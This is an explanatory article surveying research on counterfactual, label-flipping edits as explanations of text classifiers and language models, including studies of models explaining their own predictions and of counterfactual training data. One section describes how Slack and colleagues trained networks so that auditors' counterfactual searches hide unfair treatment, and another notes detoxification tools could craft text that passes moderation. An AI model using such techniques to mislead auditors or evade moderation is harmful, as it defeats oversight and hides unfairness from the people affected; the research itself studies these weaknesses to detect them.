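### Choosing sentences instead of words

The deletion method of Martens and Provost finds the influential parts of a text without attribution scores. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts it to prompts by deleting sentences instead of words. The paper uses it to find which sentences in a story prompt made a language model continue the story in a negative tone.

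A language model can write a different story each time, so one run is not enough. Their program generates ten stories from the prompt and averages the stories' sentiment scores. It then replaces one sentence of the prompt with underscores and generates ten more stories. If the average is no longer negative, that sentence is an explanation. If no single sentence is enough, the program tries combinations, starting with the smallest.

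To test whether the explanations were useful for editing, Goethals and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the sentences in the explanations without changing their meaning. GPT-4o-mini also made a second version of each prompt by paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences. OLMo then wrote stories from both versions.

| Prompt | Average negative sentiment | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
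| Original | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Random sentences paraphrased | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Sentences from the explanations paraphrased | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Random paraphrasing accounts for 0.08 of the 0.11 total drop. Goethals and colleagues point out that conversational models tend to write in a positive tone, so paraphrasing any sentence may make it more cheerful. The remaining difference of 0.03 is small compared with the variation between prompts. But the random choice included a sentence from the explanation in 31.6 percent of cases, which would make the two versions more alike and hide some of the benefit of using the explanation to choose sentences.

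Replacing single words had a larger effect in a related experiment. OLMo wrote news stories from 100 headlines containing words that had often appeared in explanations of right-leaning output. A classifier labeled 49.8 percent of the stories right-leaning. After the researchers replaced those words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the share fell to 31.4 percent. They did not test replacing random words in the same headlines, so the result does not show how much of the drop came from choosing those particular words.

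## Does a successful edit show why the classifier decided as it did?

If replacing "desperate" with "excited" changes a prediction from failure to success, the classifier treats those two requests differently, but "desperate" may not be the reason for the first prediction. Another classifier, with a bias of −1.2 and weights of +0.3 for "please" and +2.2 for "excited", ignores "desperate". The table compares its predicted probabilities of success with those of the toy request classifier.

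| Request | Toy classifier | Classifier that ignores "desperate" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am desperate, please help" | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| "Desperate" replaced with "excited" | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "Desperate" deleted | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| "Excited" added, "desperate" kept | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Both classifiers give the same probabilities before and after the replacement. But the toy classifier predicted failure because of a word in the request, while the other predicted it because a word was missing. Telling them apart requires another edit, such as deleting "desperate".

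### What else did the edit change?

A longer text usually has many edits that flip its label. For example, MiCE and human editors flipped the labels of the same film reviews by changing mostly different words. Both edits are valid evidence about the classifier, but neither is the only possible explanation of the label.

One edit can also change several properties of a text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews so that they no longer started with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see", but it also corrected the spelling. The review's score from a reward model (a model that rates text, often to train a language model) rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The spelling corrections almost certainly caused the rise, but someone who knew only the instruction might attribute it to the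 new first letter.

Odd wording may also cause the label to flip. When TIGTEC turns "crap" into "world", the classifier may be responding to the loss of an insult or to a sentence unlike any in its training data. Some outputs also change for no apparent reason. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a language model that renames a story's protagonist from Sarah to Anna after a trivial change to the prompt. As a precaution, researchers can reword the text without changing its meaning and see how often that also flips the label.

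### The rewriter's own knowledge

A language model can often flip a film review's label without knowing anything about the classifier, by rewriting a negative review as a positive one. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their rewriters depend on knowledge of the classifier. They trained a logistic regression classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it learned to call positive reviews negative and negative ones positive. It was right on only 17 percent of correctly labeled test reviews.

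This classifier's labels are reversed, so a rewriter has to make a good review worse to change the label from negative to positive. The prompts told the rewriters to adapt to the reversal. The same procedures had flipped 86 to 100 percent of the labels from an accurate BERT classifier, and the table gives their flip rates on this one.

| Rewriter | Word list | Choice of versions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
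| Llama-2 | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1 | 28% | 76% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 79% | 54% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rewriters rely on prior knowledge of sentiment instead of following the classifier. Choosing among five versions worked best, but it needs only one of them to succeed. A rewriter that succeeded on 27 percent of independent attempts would succeed at least once in five attempts 79 percent of the time (1 − 0.73⁵). Adding the list of important words made the results worse, even though the list contains information about the classifier.

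The comparison has a flaw because the accurate classifier was a neural network and the reversed one was not. A logistic regression classifier trained on the correct labels would have been a better control. Still, the difference in model type is unlikely to explain GPT-4o-mini's fall from 97 to 38 percent with the word list.

When the classifier is accurate, a successful edit may mostly show that the classifier and the rewriter use the same signs of a positive review. The rewriter is likely to miss any shortcut that a person would not expect, like the shared words that classifiers seemed to rely on in QNLI. A failed edit does no harm if someone checks the classifier's label for the edited text, because the label will not have flipped.

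### Asking a model to flip its own answer

Language models can also have trouble using edits to explain their own predictions. Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. On the income task, 97 percent of the edits flipped the prediction when the prompt asked only for a flip, but 36 percent did when it asked for the smallest possible edit.

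Many of the successful edits were extreme. In 46 percent of cases, o3 tried to get a predicted price above $1.5 million by proposing the largest house the task allowed, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. That edit works, as anyone could have guessed, but it doesn't show which smaller house would have been enough.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures. The models seem to be bad at predicting their own answers. In 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning transcripts, the researchers found no explicit attempt to do so, and the reasoning often referred to some other model's decision boundary. Instructing DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. An unstable decision boundary doesn't explain the failures, since 91.4 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed income edits still failed under all 50 rewordings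 of the task. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report better results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families on film reviews and on sentence pairs labeled for entailment. The table gives the flip rates with a plain prompt for the smallest and largest model of each family.

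| Family | Size in parameters | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| LLaMA-3 | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

On average, each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, and they measured how far each edit overshot the boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured only how similar the edit was to the original. Larger models may also flip more labels because they are better at writing positive reviews, which requires no knowledge of their own decision boundaries.

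In another version of the experiment, the model first listed the words behind its label and then changed only those. Of the three prompts tested, this one most often produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had highlighted in the same texts. Kalyvas and colleagues warn that such edits look more human but are less faithful. Their figures only partly support the claim that the edits are less faithful. Over all 20 combinations of model and task, the average flip rate was 63 percent with this prompt, 62 percent with the plain one, and 65 percent when the model wrote the edit in the same conversation as its prediction. But for the three largest Qwen models, listing the words first lowered the flip rate on both tasks.

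### Why the check needs a fresh context

Researchers can check an edit of this kind by asking the model to label the edited text. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this check on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using six datasets. They ran it both in a new conversation and in the old one, which still contained the original prediction and the request for an edit.

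In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets, answering 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed one starting weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation.

The table gives the share of edits that produced the target answer in five cases where the two conversations led to different results.

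| Model | Task | New conversation | Old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small 24B | School mathematics | 0% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 27B | School mathematics | 6% | 85% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Income | 67% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | Decisions about people | 90% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | Film reviews | 92% | 54% |

When the old conversation contains a request to make the answer 25, the model can answer 25 without solving the problem. That probably explains the high rates in mathematics. In the last two rows, the old conversation lowered the success rate instead. The comparison is unfair in both cases because the model gave its original answer before it saw any request for an edit. A later answer in the same conversation may differ because of the new text or because of the request.

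Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid edits more often than larger ones. But in their table for the plain prompt, the larger model did so more often in 12 of 18 comparisons within a model family, which fits the results of Kalyvas and colleagues.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes letting a model query a fresh copy of itself that hasn't been given the irrelevant information. The model can then use the copy's decision instead of estimating what it would have decided in other circumstances, which models do very poorly.

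### Does training help?

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used attribution scores to make training examples for two sizes of Tulu-2, a model based on Llama 2. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time to find the word that most affected the model's label, then had Tulu-2 replace it with a word that suited another label. They trained the models on 50,000 examples per task. The table gives the share of one-word edits that flipped the model's own label.

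| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 17% | 24% | 30% | 60% |
| Sentence pairs | 8% | 17% | 24% | 19% |
| News topics | 9% | 25% | 5% | 42% |

Training helped in five of the six cases. The one-word limit prevented models from raising their scores by rewriting the whole text. Training on the correct labels did not bring similar gains, so the improvement came from the explanations. But models that learned to write such edits for one task had difficulty writing them for the others.

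Karvonen and colleagues trained models on an easier task, predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behavior. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved, including on prompts from a source not used in training. But they only roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same conversations but had no special knowledge of either model. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about each other, each predicted the other model's behavior as well as that model predicted its own. The training evidently taught them facts about behavior that any model could have learned from the same data.

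The researchers trained models to explain their behavior in their own words. These explanations helped weak models predict what the explained model would do, but misled strong models because their confident, specific claims about edits were often wrong.

Training a model to explain its decisions also changes the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that it rewards explanations for matching the original model's decisions but tests them against the trained model's decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that this mismatch may matter less than expected, because models in its experiments described their own changed behavior better than the older behavior they had been trained on. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, though of a different kind from the one Karvonen and colleagues looked for and did not find.

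### Counterfactuals that hide a closer one

A classifier's developer may want its explanations to mislead. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to make unfair treatment look fair, using one tabular dataset on crime in American communities and another on credit risk in Germany.

An auditor might compare how much people in two groups would have to change to get a better prediction. Methods such as that of Wachter and colleagues change the input in small steps to look for the closest counterfactual, a changed input that gets the better prediction, but they can stop at one that is only closer than its neighbors. Slack and colleagues trained each network so that a search from the real input would end at a distant counterfactual, while a search that began after adding a small, fixed change would find a much closer one.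 In their illustration, adding half a year to a man's age gives him a much easier way to get a loan. The developer can add the change for a favored group, while an auditor who searches from the real inputs sees equal treatment.

On the crime data, Wachter and colleagues' method gave average distances of 35.7 for communities with a Black majority and 35.3 for other communities. With the hidden change, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8, a 20.1-fold reduction. For the other three search methods and the credit data, the reductions ranged from 1.8-fold to 4.5-fold. In most cases, the networks' accuracy barely changed.

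The auditor's counterfactuals in this experiment do produce the better prediction, but the auditor wrongly assumes that no much closer one exists. Asking for several counterfactuals doesn't fully solve the problem. One of the methods, DiCE, returned four at a time, and on the crime data the closest of the four was still 4.5 times as far away as necessary.

Starting the search from a randomly shifted input worked better. It reduced the factor for Wachter and colleagues' method to 1.2, but the network in that test was only 75 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent for an ordinary one. Using fewer features or a smaller network also helped. Slack and colleagues did not test text classifiers. CLOSS starts with a similar search through word embeddings, so a similar attack may be possible there, but it might not work as well.

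### Several edits and planted features

Several different edits can rule out explanations that a single edit leaves open. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a program that uses one language model to investigate another this way. It finds a surprising response, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, and compares how often the behavior occurs before and after each edit.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, wrongly described the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function had parameters named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest value it could return. With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, it returned values from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. That edit alone might have worked for some other reason, but "upper" and "lower" also triggered the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset"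 suppressed it, so the parameter names are a convincing explanation.

When an edit doesn't change Gemma's behavior, that counts against the explanation that suggested the edit. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat CHIVE's written explanations as established, because an explanation can fit every edit tried and still miss a cause.

Researchers can also plant a feature whose influence is easy to measure. For example, they might add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to a multiple-choice question, then remove it and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, an explanation of the change should mention the professor. But methods can learn to look for this kind of hint. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning that makes their answers to altered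 questions predictable. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this training brought a gain of 35 percentage points with planted hints, but only 2 points on more general questions.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method of Reber and colleagues, deals with the side effects of rewriting. Suppose a text x has some property, such as starting with a vowel. A language model rewrites it without the property, giving x₀, and then rewrites x₀ to restore the property, giving x₀₁. If R is the score from the model under study, there are two ways to estimate the property's effect:

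one rewrite: R(x) − R(x₀)

two rewrites: R(x₀₁) − R(x₀)

The review with the typos scored −7.6, and both its first rewrite (x₀) and its second (x₀₁) scored −5.6. Comparing the original with x₀ gives an effect of −2.0, as if starting with a vowel made the review much worse. Comparing x₀₁ with x₀ instead gives 0, because both have correct spelling. For a text that lacks the property, the program adds it and then removes it. RATE averages the results over many texts.

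The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter made reviews longer when it turned them positive and shorter when it turned them negative, the effect of length would not cancel. The method also assumes that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the property.

A classifier's probability is unlikely to satisfy the second assumption. In the toy classifier, adding 0.8 to a score of −0.9 raises the probability by 0.19, but adding 0.8 to a score of 1.3 raises the probability by only about 0.1. Using the score z, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, would be safer.

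Reber and colleagues tested RATE by estimating how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model, an effect they expected to be almost zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The more typos they added, the more harmful the vowel appeared, both in a simple comparison of the two groups and in an estimate using one rewrite. With two rewrites, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

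Another experiment tested whether length affects DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. It used samples of reviews chosen so that long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. As this link between length and sentiment grew stronger, comparing long and short reviews directly made length seem more important. Estimates using one rewrite were near zero but drifted downwards, while estimates using two rewrites stayed steady near zero.

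Reber and colleagues point out that RATE measures something different from a label-flipping edit. It estimates how much a property affects the score on average, so it can show that a classifier generally penalizes typos, but not whether typos were decisive for one particular review.

### What an edit has that a highlight lacks

Attribution methods often present their results as highlighted words. A highlight on "desperate" suggests that the word mattered, but a method can produce it without running the classifier on any other realistic text. A successful edit requires at least one such run. Even if the explanation drawn from the edit is wrong, the classifier did give the original and edited texts different labels, and anyone who can run it can confirm this.

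Showing a model an edit known to flip its label may also help it name the words that influenced its decision. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, asked LLaMA3-70B and GPT-4o for the most important words in a review, with or without showing them such an edit. They then masked those words and had the same model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment. When three words were masked in each long film review, LLaMA3-70B's label flipped 65 percent of the time if it had not been shown the edit and 70 or 71 percent if it had, depending on the procedure. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 44 to 46 percent. Each test used only 100 reviews, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

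Karvonen and colleagues provide stronger evidence for running the edits. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change another model's behavior, and gave it three tools that describe that model's internal activity. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior. But for edits that did change the behavior, one tool's descriptions identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

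## Does the edited text really belong to the new class?

An edit can change the classifier's label without changing how a careful reader understands the text, or the reverse. For example, a toy classifier with zero bias gives "dull" a weight of −1.5, "gripping" +1.5, "wonderful" +2.0 and every other word zero. It scores the film review "This film is dull" at −1.5, a 0.18 probability of being positive, and so labels it negative. Here are four edits to the review.

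| Edited review | Probability of positive | Classifier's label | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| This movie is dull | 0.18 | negative | negative |
| This film is dull, unlike the wonderful book | 0.62 | positive | negative |
| This film is never dull | 0.18 | negative | positive |
| This film is gripping | 0.82 | positive | positive |

Replacing "film" with "movie" changes neither the classifier's label nor the reader's, while "gripping" changes both. The review that praises the book is an adversarial example because only the classifier's label changes. The "never dull" edit changes only the reader's label. A program that searches for edits that flip the classifier's label would discard this one as a failure, even though it shows that the classifier ignores "never".

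Whether an edit is useful depends on its purpose. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an edit meant to explain a classifier has to flip the classifier's prediction, while an edit meant as training data has to flip the true label. The line about the book is a good explanation because it shows that the classifier counts praise for anything as praise for the film, but it is mislabeled as a training example of a positive review.

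### One search, two kinds of result

Pope and Fern also define adversarial examples by the reader's label, but their definition of a counterfactual doesn't depend on the reader. A search for counterfactuals can therefore return edits that change the reader's label or adversarial examples that don't.

Their experiments show how close the two searches are. They compared CLOSS with several programs that produce adversarial examples under rules meant to preserve a text's meaning, such as a minimum similarity between the old and new versions. One program, BAE, failed to flip 69 percent of RoBERTa's labels on short film reviews with those rules and 17 percent without them. Neither result shows how a reader would label the edited text, since adding a single "never" can reverse a review's meaning while leaving its wording almost unchanged.

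Pope and Fern noticed that CLOSS's edits often changed one or two sentiment words while the rest of the review still supported the old label. They suspect that the classifier reacts to a few sentiment words and ignores most of the text. The reviews in their main test averaged 57 words, and CLOSS changed about 3 percent of the tokens, or roughly two words per review. Someone who reads the whole edited review might well call it mixed or keep the old label. How often that happens is unknown, because the people who rated CLOSS's edits judged only their grammar.

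An easy test is to run a second classifier, trained for the same task, on the edited texts. Wang, Wang and Feldhus did this with edits that iFlip had made for BERT. With OLMo2-7B as the rewriter and SHAP feedback, the edits flipped BERT's label on 97 percent of the film reviews and RoBERTa's on 91 percent. On news, they flipped BERT's label 80 percent of the time and RoBERTa's 54 percent.

Switching to a second classifier can reverse the ranking of two methods. When Llama-3.3-70B edited the premises of sentence pairs, iFlip with SHAP feedback scored 52 percent and a plain FIZLE prompt 40 percent with BERT as the classifier, but with RoBERTa FIZLE led by 76 to 65 percent. This is probably because iFlip keeps revising a text until BERT gives it the target label, so its edits suit BERT in particular, while FIZLE doesn't use a classifier. Still, two classifiers trained on the same examples can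 share the same mistakes, so asking people is the better test.

### What people see, and what judge models see

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues had five language models edit news articles, film review sentences and sentence pairs, using two prompting methods. They gave 90 native English speakers 15 edited texts each and asked them to choose the best label for each text. They also had other models label the edited texts. An edited text counted as a flip if the chosen label differed from the original text's correct label.

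The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-14B with FIZLE. Every judge saw edits of the same 45 texts from each dataset.

| Judge | News | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, the rewriter itself | 58% | 93% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 98% | 80% |
| Phi4-14B | 71% | 93% | 87% |
| Mistral-Large | 62% | 93% | 82% |
| BERT | 27% | 87% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 27% | 87% | 58% |

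The flip rate for one set of news edits can be 27 or 84 percent, depending on who judges. Across the ten combinations of rewriter and method, people judged that the label had changed in an average of 58 percent of the film reviews and 75 percent of the news articles. The judge models' flip rates were mostly higher than people's on film reviews and lower on news.

Even the best judge model's flip rate differed from the human flip rate by 23 percentage points on average. Models from a different family than the rewriter, without special training on the dataset, most often came closest. BERT and RoBERTa, which had that training, were often furthest from the human rate, although they scored about 95 percent on ordinary news articles, higher than any other judge. A model that labels ordinary texts well can evidently still do poorly on edited ones, which often contain conflicting cues.

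In one example, a rewriter edited a baseball story to turn it into business news. It inserted "stock market" and changed the National League to the "National Exchange", but the story was still about the pitcher Randy Johnson and a win over the New York Mets. A judge model went back and forth between labels before choosing business. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people who have never heard of Johnson may also classify the story by the inserted words.

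The human labels are an unreliable standard. Film reviews have only two labels, so raters who guessed would report flips in half the cases, not far below the 58 percent reported. On sentence pairs, raters reported a flip for every edit by every rewriter, which is hard to believe because earlier experiments found these pairs so hard to flip. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this result to the influence of inserted keywords. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study's rating counts are also inconsistent. If 90 people rated 15 texts each, they produced 1,350 ratings, but two ratings for each of the 1,350 edits in the results would require 2,700.

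### Changing the class and keeping the content

In detoxification, a rewriter has to make a toxic message non-toxic while preserving the rest of its meaning. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) used TIGTEC for this in *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, guiding it with a classifier they had trained to recognize toxic text. They evaluated the results with a different toxicity classifier, so edits that changed only the first classifier's label did not count as successes.

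The table compares TIGTEC with three programs designed for detoxification on two collections of hateful or offensive texts, DynaHate and Social Bias Frames (SBF). Similarity is the cosine similarity between the original and the edited text.

| Program | DynaHate: non-toxic | Similarity | SBF: non-toxic | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92% | 69% | 96% | 76% |
| ParaGeDi | 90% | 71% | 92% | 76% |
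| TIGTEC | 83% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| MaRCo | 70% | 68% | 70% | 75% |

TIGTEC kept the most content but left more texts toxic than CondBERT or ParaGeDi did. Some of its changes were unnecessary. In one message, replacing a swear word with "hell" was enough, but TIGTEC also replaced "you" with "they", which changed who the message was about. Bhan and colleagues therefore ran TIGTEC again, directing it to the replacements that had mattered most to the classifier. This left up to 5 percent more of the wording intact.

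Five people also ranked the programs' outputs by toxicity, for 20 texts from each collection. On DynaHate, they agreed with the classifier that CondBERT's texts were the least toxic, but they found ParaGeDi's more toxic than TIGTEC's and MaRCo's, even though ParaGeDi had the second-highest pass rate. On SBF, they ranked those three programs about equally, while the classifier passed 92 percent of ParaGeDi's texts and 70 percent of MaRCo's. The samples were small, and a ranking reflects degrees of toxicity that a pass rate leaves out, so the two measures need not match exactly.

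Toxicity also depends more on the reader than a news topic does. Bhan and colleagues cite research in which conservative annotators were more likely than others to label African American English as toxic, and less likely to label anti-Black comments as harmful. A classifier trained on such labels learns those judgments. Bhan and colleagues also warn that a dishonest user could use a detoxification program to produce adversarial examples, which a moderation system would pass but readers would still find toxic.

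### Training data as a test

If edited texts really belong to their new classes, they should make good training examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to edit texts so that a different label became correct, then trained classifiers on the originals and the edits together (*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*). This technique is called counterfactual data augmentation. An original and its edit share most of their words but have different labels, so a classifier cannot use the shared words to tell them apart.

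A network given only the hypothesis from each premise-hypothesis pair still labeled 69 percent of ordinary test pairs correctly, so the hypotheses must contain words that hint at the label. After training that included the edited pairs, it labeled only 44 percent correctly. Many hypotheses now appeared under two labels, each time with a different premise, so those words predicted the label less well.

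For classifiers that read both sentences, the edits involved a trade-off.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300, including edits | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On edited pairs, 8,300 examples that included edits were worth more than half a million ordinary ones.

All this depends on correct labels. In logistic regression, a training step on one text changes the weight of every word in it by η(y − p), where η is the step size, p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The toy classifier gives "This film is dull, unlike the wonderful book" a probability of 0.62. With a step size of 0.1, training on that text as a positive review raises the weight of each word in it by 0.038. "Wonderful" rises from 2 to 2.038 and "dull" from −1.5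 to −1.462, so the classifier's mistake gets worse. Training on it as a negative review lowers each weight by 0.062, and the mistake shrinks. So an adversarial example is useful training data as long as it keeps its old label. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, projects that pay for human edits often catch wrong labels by having several annotators check each edit and dropping those they disagree on.

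Wang, Wang and Feldhus tested whether automatic edits can replace human ones. They trained a classifier on film reviews with and without edits, then tested it on ordinary and human-edited reviews. OLMo2-7B generated all the automatic edits.

| Edits added to the training set | Ordinary reviews | Human-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.93% | 50.09% |
| Human edits | 92.73% | 91.26% |
| Word list (Nguyen and colleagues) | 61.40% | 70.83% |
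| FIZLE | 79.93% | 71.73% |
| iFlip, probability feedback | 87.93% | 71.09% |
| iFlip, written critique | 90.73% | 71.97% |
| iFlip, SHAP feedback | 91.33% | 90.30% |
| iFlip, gradient × input feedback | 93.07% | 90.07% |

As added training data, the best iFlip edits did about as well as human ones. But the paper does not define ŷ, the label it attaches to each added text, or give the size of the training set. If ŷ is the target label, every failed edit was added with a label that BERT did not predict for it.

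Failed edits cannot explain the poor result for the word list, however. Based on BERT's predictions, 11.5 percent of the word-list edits failed to flip the label, compared with 41.5 percent of FIZLE's, yet FIZLE's edits made better training data. Nguyen and colleagues had also found no such harm in their own test, where a BERT classifier with 91 percent accuracy on film reviews stayed at 91 to 93 percent when they added word-list edits from three other rewriters. The 61.40 percent may therefore have more to do with OLMo2-7B's edits, or with the training run, than with word lists.

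Their results for sentence pairs are further evidence that flip rates are a poor guide to how well edits work as training data. With Llama-3.1 as the rewriter, choosing among ten versions flipped twice as many labels as the word list did. But the classifier trained on those edits got only 54 percent of human-edited pairs right, compared with 65 percent after training on the word-list edits, 71 percent after training on human edits and 50 percent without any edits. Using both methods together also gave 65 percent, so selecting edits by the classifier's label is not harmful in itself.

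iFlip's edits were less useful outside film reviews. Edited premises lowered accuracy on sentence pairs from 41 percent to between 37 and 40. On news, accuracy rose from 67 percent to between 78 and 82 on articles from the same collection, but on BBC articles it fell from 63 percent to between 43 and 49. Perhaps the edits taught the classifier cues that work only in the collection they came from.

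One way to avoid false labels is to have a judge model label each edit, whatever its target, so that a failed edit keeps its old label. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained BERT on 500 texts and their edits, labeled in this way. For all five rewriters, the most useful labels for ordinary news came from the specially trained BERT and RoBERTa, two judges whose labels had often differed sharply from people's. These labels raised accuracy from 77 percent to between 87 and 88. The researchers suggest that the judges helped because they resemble the model in training. The judges' labels for the news edits may also have been right and the human raters' wrong. However, every judge's labels lowered accuracy on edited news as people had labeled it, from 31 percent to between 24 and 30.

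### When correct edits are too narrow

Even correctly labeled edits can teach a classifier to ignore features it needs. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) divide the features of a text into robust ones, which determine the class, and spurious ones, which only accompany it. An ideal edit changes the robust features and leaves the spurious ones alone. If a text has several robust features and the editor changes only some of them, the classifier can learn to ignore the others. Joshi and He expect such partial edits to be common when paid workers fall back on simple patterns.

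A small example shows why. Let a be +1 if a review's adjectives are favorable and −1 if they are not, let b record in the same way whether its star rating is favorable, and let y be the label. In the original reviews, a and b always match y. An editor then reverses the adjectives and the label of every review but forgets the ratings. Over the originals and edits together,

average of a·y = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

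average of b·y = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

The ratings no longer predict the label, so the classifier learns to ignore them, as it did with the telltale words in the hypotheses. But ratings are good evidence of what a reviewer thought. CLOSS's edits are similarly narrow, since they replace two words and leave the rest of the review supporting the old label.

Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) dropped the requirement for minimal edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. Their program makes larger changes, producing text that is more natural and varied but still resembles the original. Adding these texts to the training data improved sentiment classifiers on reviews from the same source and from other sources, and in some settings they worked better than edits written by people. Training data may therefore benefit from larger edits than the smallest one that flips a label.

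## Why can an edit raise the predicted outcome and leave the real one unchanged?

Suppose 1,000 people each write a request for help with a project. Half of them have experience with similar projects, and 60 percent of their requests succeed. The other half have none, and 20 percent of theirs succeed. Wording doesn't affect anyone's chances in this example, but 80 percent of the experienced people use the word "excited", compared with 20 percent of the inexperienced people.

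| Applicants | Requests with "excited" | Successes | Requests without it | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
| Inexperienced | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 500 | 260 (52%) | 500 | 140 (28%) |

An accurate classifier that sees only the wording predicts a 52 percent chance of success when the text includes "excited" and 28 percent when it doesn't. Adding the word flips the predicted label from failure to success. But it doesn't change the applicant's real chance of success, which is still 20 percent for an inexperienced applicant and 60 percent for an experienced one.

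"Excited" predicts success because it is a sign of experience. The classifier has made no mistake in using it, and more data of the same kind would not change its predictions. But the word is no longer a sign of experience when applicants add it because an editing program suggested it.

### Finding a word and adding one

A causal graph is a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. In this example, arrows run from experience to both wording and success, but none runs from wording to success. Experience is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other.

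Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing and intervening with the example of a lawn sprinkler. The season affects how long people run their sprinklers, so someone who finds one running learns something about the season. Someone who turns it on learns nothing about the season. In the graph, turning on the sprinkler by hand removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. The notation for such an intervention is do(…), and for the requests it gives a different result from observation:

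P(success | "excited") = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52

P(success | do("excited")) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

The first line describes people who chose the word themselves, 80 percent of whom are experienced. The second describes what would happen if everyone used it, so it uses the shares for all applicants. Removing the word from every request would also give 0.40, so the word has zero effect.

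If the old records include each applicant's experience, one can find this effect without an experiment by comparing requests within each group. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, build on this method, called backdoor adjustment:

effect = Σ P(group) × [P(success | word, group) − P(success | no word, group)]

For the requests, this is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.

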